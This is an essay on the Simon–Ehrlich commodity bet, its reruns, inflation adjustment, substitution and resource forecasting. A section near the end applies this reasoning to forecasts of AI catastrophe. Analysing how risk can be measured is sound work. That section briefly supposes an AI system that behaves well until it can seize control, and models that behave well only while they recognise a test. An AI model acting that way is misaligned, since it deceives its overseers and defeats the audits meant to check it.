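Simon took the lower prices to mean that supplies had become more plentiful, and he offered to bet again for $20,000. Ehrlich said the bet didn't mean anything. Meadows (1991), who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, quotes him comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, but he worried more about the planet's shrinking capacity to absorb what people do to it. He later attributed the lower prices to the recession of the early 1980s, which had slowed demand for industrial metals, and to the price of oil, which was exceptionally high in 1980 and exceptionally low in 1990.

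Meadows thought most of the explanations were partly right. Technology had helped, since fiber optics were replacing copper wire and aluminum was replacing tin. Simon had also been lucky to start at a price peak. But she gave the most space to a third argument, that price was the wrong measure because it has almost nothing to do with physical scarcity until a deposit is nearly exhausted. On this view, Ehrlich should have bet on the grade of ore that miners dig or the capital they need to produce a ton of metal, though she admitted such figures are hard to find.

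Ore grade is also an imperfect measure of scarcity, because miners turn to poorer ore both when the rich ore is gone and when a new process makes poor ore worth digging. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* credits the fall in copper's price to a new extraction method, and such a method can lower the average grade and the price at the same time.

Tin shows how poorly a price can reflect physical scarcity. In the early 1980s the International Tin Council, a body of producing and consuming governments, bought up tin to support the price. It ran out of money in October 1985 and the price crashed. Simon had offered to bet only on materials that governments did not control, so tin arguably should not have been in the basket. He would still have won without tin, but by much less.

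### How far did the metals fall?

Accounts of the bet disagree about how far prices fell. Pooley and Tupy put the fall at 36% after inflation, and Pooley repeated that figure in Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*. NPR (2014) put the average fall at 50%. Ritchie writes that the $1,000 basket had dropped by $576, or 58%.

The 36% and the 58% come from the same check. The consumer price index averaged 82.4 in 1980, according to the Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026), and 130.7 in 1990, according to the Official Data Foundation's *$100 in 1940 is worth $933.57 in 1990*. A basket that cost $1,000 in 1980 would therefore have cost 1,000 × 130.7/82.4, or about $1,586, in 1990 if it had merely kept up with inflation. The check is 58% of the first amount and 36% of the second:

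576 / 1,000 = 0.58

576 / 1,586 = 0.36

So 58% is correct if the two sides settled in 1980 dollars, and 36% if they settled in 1990 dollars. Ritchie's figures for the separate metals support 36%. She found that tin and tungsten had become more than 60% cheaper, copper about 20% cheaper, and nickel and chromium only slightly cheaper. If tin and tungsten each fell 65% and copper fell 20%, nickel and chromium would each have had to fall 70% for the five to average 58%, which contradicts her finding that they fell only slightly. Ehrlich's group therefore most probably lost about $363 in 1980 money, and the $576 is the same sum in 1990 money.

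If $576 was the shortfall against $1,586, the metals cost about $1,010 in 1990, almost the same as in 1980. Without the inflation clause, the bet would have been close to a draw. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) write in *Luck or skill* that all five metals had become cheaper even before adjusting for inflation. That can't be right if the total hardly changed, because tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88, so at least one other metal must have risen. Ehrlich's statement that three of the five fell fits better.

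### Running the bet again

Kiel and colleagues treated every year from 1900 as the start of a new bet on the same five metals. They took prices from the US Geological Survey, assumed equal spending on each metal, adjusted for consumer price inflation, and calculated the value of the basket ten and twenty-five years later.

Pooley and Tupy kept the metals but divided each price by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers to get the price in hours of work. In a second run they left out the years when the United States was at war. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, analyzed the bet as a financial contract in which Simon had sold the metals short, so he gained if their prices fell, and simulated many possible decades. Ritchie treated each metal in each calendar decade as a separate bet. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, widened the basket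 by using the economist David Jacks's index of 42 commodities.

| Rerun | Bets | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year bets, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich, 61.6% of the time |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 twenty-five-year bets, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich, 59.5% |
| Human Progress, in hours of work | 110 ten-year bets, 1900–2019 | Simon, 54.2% |
| Human Progress, without war years | 73 of those bets | Simon, 69.9% |
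| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated decades | Ehrlich, 63% |
| Our World in Data | One metal at a time, decades since 1900 | About even |
| Kirchner | 42 commodities, 1980–1990 and 1990–2000 | Simon, both times |

The 69.9% is the least convincing figure in the table. Pooley and Tupy justify leaving out war years by citing the war clause in the original contract, and they count the War on Terror as a war. That removes bets that ended in the 2000s, when China's new factories and cities were pushing up metal prices, a boom that had little to do with the fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. One of the excluded bets ran from 1998 to 2008, the best ten years for Ehrlich in the whole record.

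Emmett and Grabowski's simulation favored Ehrlich 63% to 37%, as quoted in Sex, Drugs and Economics' *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022). They modeled the simulated decades on a single price history, so generating more of them adds no evidence about the trend. They also argue, more usefully, that Simon should have bet against as many resources as possible, because a handful of metals can depart from the general trend by luck.

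Jacks's index is the nearest thing to such a bet. Kirchner reports that it was higher in 2010 than in 2000, after the Chinese boom, but still lower than in 1980. It was also lower in 2024 than in 1980, although copper and chromium had become more expensive by then. Jacks sees a modest upward trend since 1950. Ritchie sees almost no trend in the prices of the five metals since 1900, or in research on mineral prices since 1840. She finds this impressive because the world now mines about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900, and 250 times as much nickel. Flat prices despite that growth count against predictions of rapid depletion, but they only moderately support Simon, who expected prices to fall.

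### Why 99 bets are worth about ten

Ten-year bets starting in 1950 and 1951 share nine years, so Ehrlich could win ten bets in a row because of a single boom, or Simon because of a single slump. Kiel and colleagues' data cover 108 years, enough for ten separate decade-long bets but only four separate twenty-five-year bets.

Because the windows overlap, 61.6% is weak evidence that Ehrlich had an advantage. If neither side had one, each bet would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of getting at least 61 heads in 99 independent tosses is a little over 1%, so a reader who counts every window as an independent bet will conclude that the metals tend to get more expensive. But the windows cover only about ten separate decades, and the chance of getting at least six heads in ten tosses is 38%. Ehrlich's lead is about what luck would produce, and so is Simon's 54.2%. In 2005, McClintick and Emmett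 looked only at separate decades and gave Simon five out of ten. Betting on each metal separately, as Ritchie did, gives more bets but not five times the evidence, because metal prices tend to rise and fall together with world industry.

The average gain is also misleading because it can be positive when prices have no upward trend. Kiel and colleagues found that Ehrlich would have gained an average of 12.8% per ten-year bet. Suppose a price doubles in one decade and halves in the next. Ehrlich gains 100% and then loses 50%, an average gain of 25% per bet, although the price is back where it began. Big booms also weigh heavily in an average. In a 2009 version with data to 2007, Kiel and colleagues had 98 bets and an average gain of 10.5%. Adding 2008 brought one more bet and raised the average to 12.8%. If nothing else in the data changed, that one bet must have returned about 240%.

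### Dollars, inflation or hours of work

Economists adjust a price by dividing it by a deflator. Simon and Ehrlich used consumer prices, and Pooley and Tupy used wages. Over the 119 years to 2019, the choice determines who wins. The dollar price of the five-metal basket rose 2,909%, about thirtyfold, so Ehrlich wins in unadjusted dollars. Consumer prices also rose about thirtyfold, so the basket's price adjusted for inflation was roughly unchanged. Hourly pay rose 23,485%, or nearly 236-fold, so the basket's price in hours of work fell 87.2%.

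Hours of work are a good measure of what a worker can afford, which Simon cared about. But adjusting metal prices for wages can make metals look less scarce because of progress elsewhere in the economy. Over the period, pay rose about 1.7% a year faster than consumer prices, mainly because workers became more productive in every kind of job. On this measure, metal prices would have had to outpace inflation by about 19% in an average decade for Ehrlich to break even. A haircut takes about as much labor as it did in 1900, and nobody would say haircuts had become more abundant if their price had merely kept pace with wages. Yet any product whose price rises more slowly than wages looks more abundant on this measure.

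The consumer price index has a bias that works the other way. It is slow to reflect new products and better quality, and in 1996 a commission advising the US Senate estimated that it overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. Correcting for an overstatement of even half a point a year over 119 years would turn a flat real price for the basket into a rise of about 80%. The long-run record favors Simon when prices are measured against wages, but when they are measured against consumer prices, the result depends on a correction that economists still argue about.

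The end date matters as much. Suppose two people had copied the original bet in 2016, with $200 on each of five metals. Copper cost a little under $5,000 a tonne that year and passed $13,000 in January 2026. Tungsten rose even more after China, which mines about four-fifths of the world's supply, began to require export licenses for it in February 2025. At cautious estimates of two and a half times the 2016 price for copper and four times for tungsten, those two holdings are now worth $500 and $800. Inflation over the decade was about 40%, so the basket has to reach $1,400 for the pessimist to win, and the other three metals, which cost $600 together in 2016, need to be worth only $100. If the bet were adjusted for wages instead, the basket would have to reach about $1,500, and the pessimist would still win.

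So Ehrlich's heirs would collect in 2026, while someone who took his side from 2010 to 2020 would probably have paid. But tungsten has the same flaw as tin. A government's export policy drove much of its price rise, just as a council of governments propped up the price of tin before the 1985 crash. Anyone who dismisses Simon's win because of the oil shock should be equally cautious about a win for Ehrlich's side in 2026.

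### The weight of one lost bet

How far Simon's win should have moved a neutral reader depends on how confidently each side expected its own result. Suppose pessimists had given an 80% chance that metal prices would rise, and optimists 30%. The pessimists would then have given a fall a 20% chance and the optimists 70%, so the likelihood ratio would be 70/20 = 3.5 in favor of the optimists. A reader who began at even odds would end up 78% confident in the optimists' view. If the pessimists had instead said 60% and the optimists 50%, the ratio would be 50/40 = 1.25, and the same reader would end up at 56%.

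The right pair of figures depends on how strong a trend each side expected compared with the ordinary swings of the market. Let real prices have a trend of *g* a year, and let random changes have a standard deviation of *s* a year. Over *T* years the trend adds up to *gT*, while independent random changes grow only with the square root of *T*, because some of them cancel. The chance that prices end higher is then approximately:

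P(rise) = Φ(g√T / s)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The next table compares a pessimist who expects real prices to rise 1% a year with an optimist who expects them to fall 1% a year. It uses swings of 11% a year, a figure that is invented but not extreme.

| Length of bet | Pessimist's chance of a rise | Optimist's chance of a rise | Likelihood ratio of a fall |
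|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 61% | 39% | 1.6 |
| 50 years | 74% | 26% | 2.8 |
| 100 years | 82% | 18% | 4.5 |

A ten-year bet could never have settled a dispute about trends this gradual, and even a century-long one would leave much doubt. Using the size of the fall as well as its direction helps a little, raising the likelihood ratio for a 36% fall from 1.6 to about 2.1 under the same assumptions.

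By contrast, the formula gives a pessimist who expected prices to rise 3% a year an 81% chance of winning over ten years, close to the 80% in the first example. Ehrlich's public statements about resources sounded closer to this forecast than to one of 1% a year, and he picked the metals himself. He later insisted that he had known they were not critical indicators, which may be true, but he also thought he had a good chance of winning. The bet should therefore count against Ehrlich's own view by a factor of about three, and hardly at all against a pessimist who had expected slow and irregular increases.

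The difference grows when more decades are counted. Judging by Kirchner's account, Jacks's index fell in the 1980s and 1990s, rose in the 2000s and fell in the 2010s. With the 80% and 30% figures, three falls and a rise favor the optimists by a factor of 3.5³ × 30/80, or about 16. With 60% and 50%, the factor is 1.25³ × 50/60, or about 1.6. Four decades of commodity prices are therefore strong evidence against the fast version of scarcity but very weak evidence against the slow one.

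### The counter-offer of 1995

On May 12, 1995, Simon challenged environmentalists in a newspaper to bet on "any trend pertaining to material human welfare". According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, Ehrlich and Schneider replied in the same newspaper three days later with the list of 15 trends that Simon turned down. They offered to bet $1,000 per trend that it would get worse over ten years.

Five of the trends concerned the air. Ehrlich and Schneider expected warmer years, more carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and low-level ozone, and more sulfur dioxide in Asia. Seven concerned land, food and nature. They expected the amount of fertile cropland, soil, rice and wheat, and ocean fish per person to fall, along with firewood per person in poor countries, the area of untouched tropical forest, and the number of species. The last three were more AIDS deaths, falling sperm counts, and a wider gap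 in wealth between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

Simon replied that he did not bet on "particular physical conditions such as the ozone layer". All Our Yesterdays' *May 12, 1995* (2023) quotes Schneider, who found it absurd not to count the loss of the ozone layer as a loss of welfare. Simon had other reasons besides his comparison with the Olympic track. He thought government policy caused some environmental problems, which made them a poor test of free markets. He also believed that pollution tends to rise while a country industrializes and fall once its people are rich enough to want clean air, so ten bad years in Asia would not have surprised him.

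Simon would have lost badly. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again*, checked all 15 trends against the best data they could find. By 2004 Ehrlich and Schneider had won eleven and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call, so Simon would have owed a net $10,000. The second part of the study extended the record to the latest available figures, and the score became nine to three, again with three uncertain. The clearest reversal was in AIDS deaths, which rose over the decade, as Ehrlich and Schneider had predicted, and later fell steeply.

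Desrochers and colleagues conclude that the evidence largely supports Simon, despite the nine-to-three score against him. Their verdict depends on how the indicators are weighted. They regard several as poorly measured or barely relevant, and they give more weight to the measures that Simon said he would have accepted. A baby born in 1994 could expect to live 66.1 years, compared with 68.7 for one born in 2004 and 72.6 for one born in 2018. Fish consumption per person, including farmed fish, rose 7% in the first decade and another 17% by 2015. Of the measures Simon named, only skin cancer went against him, and it rose only mildly.

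In *Truth Serum*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan makes the best defense of Simon's refusal. He argues that anyone can write terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent will accept them, and that a bet is useful evidence only if both sides agree beforehand that the measure counts. Many of the 15 trends would have come out the same way whoever was right, and when both sides give an outcome a 95% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1, so losing a bet on it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Cropland per person, for example, shrinks whenever population grows faster than farmland, and Simon expected that because better yields let farmers feed more people from less land. Families also burn less firewood as they get richer because they buy gas stoves.

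But Caplan's defense doesn't cover everything on the list. Simon arguably should have accepted the bet on rice and wheat per person, because a shortage of basic grains would have hurt people directly. His own favorite measures also favored his side. Life expectancy had been rising for decades, and a pessimist who expected a collapse in 2040 could have predicted that it would still be rising in 2004. Life expectancy was, however, a fair test of Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that death rates would rise almost at once.

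Physical measures can make good bets when the two sides expect different readings. In 1990 the climate scientist James Hansen bet $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record. He agreed that the year had to set records on land, at the sea surface and in the lower atmosphere. Hugh Ellsaesser, a skeptical climatologist, took the bet, and Meadows reports that Hansen won within six months. Requiring three separate records made it hard for Hansen to win by choosing the measurement that favored him, though Ellsaesser still thought Hansen had been lucky.

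Simon found one more opponent in 1996, when he bet David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University, $1,000 that the inflation-adjusted price of timber would fall over the next five years. The price rose. Simon paid in 1997, four years early, because he expected it to stay up, and it did. Timber was the main exception that Barnett and Morse had found to the falling cost of raw materials, so Simon had chosen the bet for which the historical record supported him least. His loss is weaker evidence about resources in general than Ehrlich's. The formula gives a five-year bet a ratio of only 1.4 with the same trends and swings as before, and the price of one commodity usually swings more than the price of a basket of five.

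### Proxies for AI risk

Human control over AI has no market price, so people who want to test a claim about AI catastrophe before its deadline have to use proxies. Four common ones are capability benchmarks, incident counts, measures of human welfare, and real interest rates.

Capability benchmarks are standard tests of what AI models can do in areas such as mathematics or programming. Researchers who fear a catastrophe expect scores to rise, because they think the danger comes from very capable systems. So do people who expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone richer. A higher score therefore does little to distinguish between the two views. Its likelihood ratio is near 1, like that of carbon dioxide in the 1995 offer. It is strong evidence only against a forecast that progress would stall. A stall would be more informative. If scores on new and harder tests stopped improving for five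 years, every forecast of catastrophe in the early 2030s would become less probable.

Incident counts record cases in which AI systems cause harm or act against instructions. The two views differ on this measure. If catastrophe is likely, serious incidents should become more frequent relative to use, and harder to contain, as the systems grow more capable. If ordinary engineering can handle the problem, the rate should fall, as accident rates did in aviation. The raw count can't show which view is right, because it also rises with use and with stricter reporting rules. If incidents double while use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third. A low rate doesn't settle the question either, because an AI system that was planning to take control would have reason to behave well until it could succeed. Some pessimists would therefore expect few incidents in the years before a takeover.

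Simon would have chosen welfare measures, such as life expectancy and income. They suit harms that build up gradually, like hunger, but are nearly useless for judging a forecast of a sudden event until it happens, which is the point of Ehrlich's joke about the man falling past the tenth floor. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, life expectancy would look healthy until mid-2030. Welfare measures can test Shlegeris's forecast, because disruption of ordinary life by November 2027 would itself be a change in welfare. They can also test any promise that AI will make most people much better off by a given year.

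Real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation, are the closest equivalent to the metal prices of 1980. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed them as a test in 2023. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers and more borrowers, rates should rise in either case. A common textbook formula, with a term added for the risk of death, makes this explicit:

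r = ρ + h + θg

The real interest rate *r* equals ρ + *h* + θ*g*. Here ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, other things equal, and *h* is the yearly chance that a catastrophe kills everyone. Yearly growth in consumption per person is *g*, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% and investors expect no catastrophe, the rate is 3%. Hubinger's 10% within a decade is about 1.05% a year, and if every investor believed it, the rate would rise to about 4%. If investors instead expected no catastrophe but 5% growth, it would rise to 6%.

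The prospect of catastrophe and the prospect of an AI boom therefore both raise real interest rates, and the boom may raise them more. Suppose the chance that real rates rise by a percentage point within five years is 45% if catastrophe is likely, 50% if AI brings a boom without catastrophe, and 25% if AI spreads slowly like earlier technologies. The likelihood ratio for catastrophe after such a rise is then 45/25 = 1.8 against slow change, but 45/50 = 0.9 against the boom. The rise is decent evidence that investors expect a large change, but it isn't useful evidence about whether people will survive that change.

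Interest rates can also move for reasons unrelated to the forecast being tested, as commodity prices did during the oil shocks. Government deficits and heavy borrowing to build data centers push rates up, whatever anyone believes about extinction. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which pushes rates down. And an investor who is sure of a catastrophe has few ways to profit from being right. The main one is to borrow now and spend the money before the catastrophe, but banks are reluctant to lend for that. A low rate is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a low copper price is of plentiful copper, since a trader who thinks copper is too cheap can buy it and expect to profit if right.

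A measure is more informative when the two sides expect different results on it. For example, independent auditors could give each new generation of AI models realistic work in which the models could break their instructions without obvious consequences, and record how often they do. An optimist might give a 70% chance that the average rate for 2029 and 2030 will be less than half the average for 2026 and 2027, and a pessimist might give 35%. If the rate falls that far, the odds double in the optimist's favor. If it doesn't, they shift towards the pessimist by a factor of 65/30, or about 2.2. Two-year averages reduce the influence of one unusual year, which is also why Ehrlich and Schneider compared three-year averages of temperature. The auditors would have to change the tasks while keeping the difficulty constant, because models that recognize an old test may behave well only while taking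 it.

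## Testing assumptions about substitution and innovation

Most cornucopian forecasts depend on a chain of responses to scarcity. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers then use less of it, miners look for more, scrap dealers recover it from old products, manufacturers switch to substitutes, and researchers invent alternatives. Simon was right that people usually respond, but each response takes time and can fail.

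| Response | Usual delay | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The price rises | Days to years | Somebody owns the resource and sells it |
| Buyers economize | Weeks to a few years | They pay the higher price themselves and can manage with less |
| Miners find and dig more | Often more than ten years for a new mine | Deposits exist, and whoever finds them can profit |
| Scrap dealers recycle | Decades, if the material is in buildings | The material survives being used |
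| Manufacturers switch | Years, while they redesign products | Another material does the job and is not scarce too |
| Researchers invent | Decades, sometimes never | Somebody pays them long before there is a result |

A resource's price can rise well before a shortage, as the economist Harold Hotelling explained in 1931. A mine owner can sell ore now and bank the money at 5% interest, or leave the ore in the ground. Waiting makes sense only if the profit on each ton will grow by at least 5% a year. Owners who expect a shortage therefore hold ore back, which raises today's price while there is still time to adapt. This early signal disappears if nobody owns the resource, if owners fear that a government will seize it, or if they don't see the shortage coming.

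### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose a resource becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, meaning machines and buildings. Then σ is the percentage by which firms increase the capital they use per unit of the resource. The constant-elasticity production function keeps this number the same at every level of scarcity:

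Y = (aK^ψ + bL^ψ + cR^ψ)^(1/ψ), where σ = 1/(1 − ψ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and R is annual resource use. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* sum to 1. The next table shows an invented economy with weights of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, where capital and labor stay the same while resource use falls. Output starts at 100%.

| Resource use | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
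| Half | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| A tenth | 69% | 89% | 93% |
| A hundredth | 17% | 79% | 91% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 90% |

If σ is above 1, ψ is positive, and the economy can still produce output from its other inputs when the resource term shrinks to zero.

If σ is below 1, ψ is negative, and output can never exceed c^(1/ψ) × R, however many machines people build. In the σ = 0.5 column, the ceiling is twenty times R. Because the stock is finite, R must eventually approach zero, and output must also approach zero unless technology improves.

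If σ equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^b × R^c. Production still requires the resource, but output per unit of resource has no upper limit, so a growing stock of capital might make up for a dwindling resource forever. Solow showed in 1974 that with a constant population, no technical progress and capital that never wears out, people can keep consumption constant forever if and only if capital's share of income exceeds the resource's share, or a > c (Groth, 2015, *Natural resources and economic growth*).

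The proof assumes that people invest the same amount every year, so capital grows in a straight line. To keep output constant, resource use must then fall in proportion to K^(−a/c). Total future use is finite only when a/c is greater than 1. Otherwise, any finite stock runs out.

Real economies pass this test easily, because capital earns many times as much as natural resources do. If capital earns 30% of income and resources earn 5%, doubling the capital lets the economy produce the same output with 1/64 of the resource. If capital is also worth three years' output and people invest 5% of output a year, a stock equal to twelve years of current use lasts forever, which is hard to believe of oil. Groth points out that a resource must have some physical minimum below which it can't do its job, so the formula can't hold at very low levels of resource use.

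The evidence on the value of σ for energy is inconclusive, and the table suggests one reason. When resource use falls by half, the three economies are within two percentage points of each other, so data from mild shortages can hardly show which one resembles ours. A low σ should also raise the share of income that goes to resource owners as resources become scarcer relative to capital. That share hasn't risen, but fast technical progress would explain this just as well as easy substitution would.

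Technical progress can sustain an economy even when substitution is difficult (low σ). Groth notes that generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity took nearly seven pounds of coal in 1900 and less than one by the 1960s, an improvement of about 3% a year. A stock worth fifty years at current use lasts forever if use falls 2% a year, because total future use is then R/0.02 = 50R, where R is current annual use. Efficiency gains of 3% a year would more than make up for that decline. The cornucopian case therefore requires either easy substitution or continued technical progress. The Sussex group assumed continued progress when it altered World3.

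### Jevons and the replacement for coal

Jevons saw that efficiency doesn't necessarily save fuel. If engines become 10% cheaper to run and people then want 20% more engine power, they burn more coal. Power stations burned far more coal in the 1960s than in 1900, despite the sevenfold gain in efficiency, and the world now burns more coal than ever.

Jevons was also right that Britain could not keep expanding its coal output at the rate of the 1860s. Britain mined about 84 million tons in 1861, and output was growing by 3.5% a year. He calculated that a century of such growth would bring output to 2.6 billion tons a year, and he used this absurd total to argue that the growth had to stop. Output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913 and had fallen to about 190 million by 1961. Britain also lost its industrial lead, as he had feared, partly to the United States, which had cheaper coal.

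Jevons misjudged what would replace coal. He considered wind, tides and petroleum, and thought petroleum was better than coal for many purposes but scarcer and less certain. Oil and natural gas later replaced coal in many uses. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, with plenty of coal still underground. According to John Maynard Keynes, Jevons applied the same reasoning about scarcity to paper, and bought so much of it that his children had not used it up fifty years after his death.

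Nobody in 1865 could have named coal's replacement with confidence. The oil industry was six years old, and the first practical gasoline car was twenty years away. Jevons could reasonably call the substitute unproven, but he was wrong to treat the absence of a proven substitute in 1865 as good evidence that there would be none in 1913.

### The research behind the Green Revolution

Ehrlich made a similar mistake about food, although by 1968 the new technology already existed. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government set up a program to improve Mexican crops, and the plant breeder Norman Borlaug joined it a year later. Tall wheat falls over when fertilizer makes its heads heavy, so in the 1950s Borlaug's team crossed Mexican wheat with a short-stemmed Japanese variety. Farmers had the new seed by 1962. Mexico's wheat yields roughly tripled in twenty years.

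India imported 18,000 tons of the Mexican seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from a record 12 million tons in 1965 to more than 16 million in 1968, the year *The Population Bomb* appeared, and 20 million in 1970. Farmers planted more land with wheat, and yields per hectare rose by about a third between 1965 and 1970 and are now nearly four times the 1965 figure. In 1966, the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, which the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations had set up in 1960, released a short rice variety called IR8. In trials with fertilizer, it yielded nearly ten tons a hectare, compared with about two on ordinary Asian farms. Meanwhile, population growth peaked at about the time Ehrlich was writing and has since fallen by more than half, according to Noahpinion.

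The timing of the Green Revolution supports both sides. India's record harvest came about 24 years after the Mexican program began. At the same pace, a program begun in 1958 would have reached Indian farmers in the early 1980s. Foundations and governments funded the work long before anyone could sell the seed, so high grain prices did not start it. Anyone who cites the Green Revolution as proof that adaptation will come should therefore be able to say who has already been working on the new problem for twenty years.

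### Hubbert's curve

Hubbert, who worked for Shell, presented his forecast to American oil engineers in 1956. He estimated how much oil the United States, not counting Alaska, would ever produce, and drew a bell-shaped curve of annual output with that total as the area beneath it. In its usual mathematical form, with Q for all the oil produced so far, U for the ultimate total and *k* for the early growth rate, the curve is:

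annual output = kQ(1 − Q/U)

Output peaks when Q reaches half of U, which happens ln(U/Q − 1)/k years from now. Americans had pumped about 52 billion barrels (Q) by 1956. With *k* at 7%, an ultimate total (U) of 150 billion barrels puts the peak in 1965, and 200 billion puts it around 1971. Hubbert gave 1965 and 1970. A third more oil delayed the peak by only about six years. Similarly, in *The Limits to Growth*, having five times the reserves of a mineral only doubled how long it would last.

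Hubbert's forecast that American oil output would peak around 1970 is one of the best long-range forecasts in the resource debate, even if the date came from the higher of his two estimates of total recoverable oil. Output peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and fell for most of the next four decades. His world forecast failed. He assumed 1,250 billion recoverable barrels and a peak around 2000, at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. In 2000 the world produced about twice that, and output kept rising. Campbell and Laherrère forecast in 1998 that conventional oil would peak before 2010. They did better than their critics usually admit, because conventional crude output has hardly grown since the mid-2000s, but other kinds of oil made up the difference.

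The largest surprise came in the United States, where output fell to 5 million barrels a day in 2008 and then rose past the 1970 record to more than 13 million by 2024. Drillers had learned to turn their wells sideways through shale and crack the rock with high-pressure water. The federal government was funding shale research in the 1970s, and the Texas company Mitchell Energy drilled its first well in the Barnett Shale in 1981 but did not find a cheap way to fracture the rock until the late 1990s. The country has now produced more oil than Hubbert's higher estimate of what it would ever produce. The weak point in his method was U, which he treated as fixed by geology although it also depends on prices and technique.

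A bet on oil shows how slow the chain can be. In *Twilight in the Desert* (2005), the investment banker Matthew Simmons argued from about 200 technical papers that Saudi Arabia's fields were nearing decline. In August 2005, with oil at $65 a barrel, he bet the journalist John Tierney $10,000 that the average price in 2010 would exceed $200 in 2005 dollars. The 2010 average was $80, or $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons died in August 2010, and his colleagues paid the bet.

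Tierney won before shale oil mattered much, since American output in 2010 was still little more than half its 1970 level. The 2008 recession had cut demand, and Saudi output had held up. Simmons needed real prices to rise about 25% a year for five years to win, so his loss is strong evidence against a sudden Saudi collapse but only weak evidence about gradual depletion. Prices stayed near $100 from 2011 to 2014, which paid for thousands of shale wells, then fell by half when the new oil reached the market. About ten years passed between the start of the price rise and the glut.

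The metals in Simon's bet also became cheaper in the 1980s for specific reasons. Miners had long known of large deposits of copper oxide ore that smelters couldn't use economically. A newer process dissolves the copper in acid, concentrates it with a solvent and recovers the metal with an electric current. A copper plant using this process opened at the Bluebird mine in Arizona in 1968, though the Adam Smith Institute dates the first one to 1982. The method therefore took over a decade to affect the world price. Tin producers and buyers had adapted while the price was still high. The International Tin Council's support price had encouraged new mines in Brazil and helped aluminum take over the market for drinks cans. When the council ran out of money, the market price fell to reflect these changes.

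The institute says Simon was really betting that things like this would keep happening. That defense is reasonable, but it means his forecast depended on how often lucky breaks occur, and ten years is a short time to count on one.

### Things without a price or a substitute

Pessimists can accept all of this and still reply that the worst dangers lie outside the market. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so no price rises as it fills with carbon dioxide. Groth adds that many environmental economists put σ below 1 for clean air, water and a stable climate, because manufactured goods are poor substitutes for them. A richer person can buy an air conditioner to make up for a hotter summer, but beyond some point more goods hardly help.

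Sulfur dioxide pollution has often fallen as countries got richer, as Simon expected, though economists dispute how general the pattern is. Carbon dioxide emissions and species loss have not followed this pattern. Sulfur dioxide mostly harms people near its source, who can vote against it, whereas carbon dioxide from one country spreads over the whole planet. People have even less self-interest in preventing harm to animals. Noahpinion, which is scathing about Ehrlich's famine predictions, agrees with the pessimists here and estimates that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by 85% since humans arrived.

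Fisheries add a threshold. In a common model, a fish stock S grows by rS(1 − S/M) a year, where M is the most the sea can support. Growth is fastest at half of M, and the largest catch that can go on forever is rM/4. If fleets take exactly that much, the stock changes each year by:

−(r/M)(S − M/2)²

This is never positive, so a stock that falls below the halfway mark keeps falling. Suppose M is a million tons and *r* is 40%. Fleets take 100,000 tons a year, and one bad season reduces the stock from 500,000 tons to 450,000. Over the next 25 years it loses only another 50,000 tons. The remaining 400,000 disappear over the next 20.

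Fleets off Newfoundland took about 800,000 tons of northern cod in 1968, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992 because hardly any were left. Sonar and better trawlers had kept catches high while the stock shrank, and some of the scientists' estimates of the stock relied on those catches. Innovation had therefore both worsened the shortage and hidden it. Diners switched to other fish, but the towns that depended on cod had more trouble replacing it as a source of income.

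Cornucopians can answer that governments can create the missing price with a carbon tax or tradable fishing quotas, and that solar panels became about 90% cheaper in the 2010s. These points show that a missing market doesn't rule out adaptation, but the adaptation then depends on politics and subsidy as well as self-interest.

The pessimists also argue that earlier inventions don't guarantee the next one. Simon's rule was to extend a past trend unless there was a convincing reason to expect the future to differ. That is sensible when the new problem resembles the old ones, but the famous successes leave out substitutes that fell short of expectations. Hubbert, for example, expected nuclear power to replace fossil fuels. Reactors work, but they supply only about a tenth of the world's electricity.

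A simple model, close to one that the economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal studied in 1974, puts a number on the worry. If researchers have a chance *h* each year of finding a replacement and the old resource lasts T years, then:

P(in time) = 1 − e^(−hT)

If inventors have a 5% chance each year of finding a substitute for a scarce resource, the probability that they find one within thirty years is about 79%. Within ten years it is about 40%, even if the inventors are just as talented.

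### Four questions for a catastrophe claim

The resource cases suggest four questions to ask when someone claims that adaptation will or won't prevent a disaster. The table gives the answers for three of the cases.

| Question | Oil after 2004 | Indian wheat in the 1960s | Newfoundland cod |
|---|---|---|---|
| What adapts? | Drilling methods | Seed, fertilizer and irrigation | Diners, but not the fish |
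| How fast? | About ten years, using older research | About 24 years from the first research | Too slowly to save the stock |
| Who is paid to do it? | Drillers, by high prices | Breeders, by foundations and governments | Hardly anyone, until the closure |
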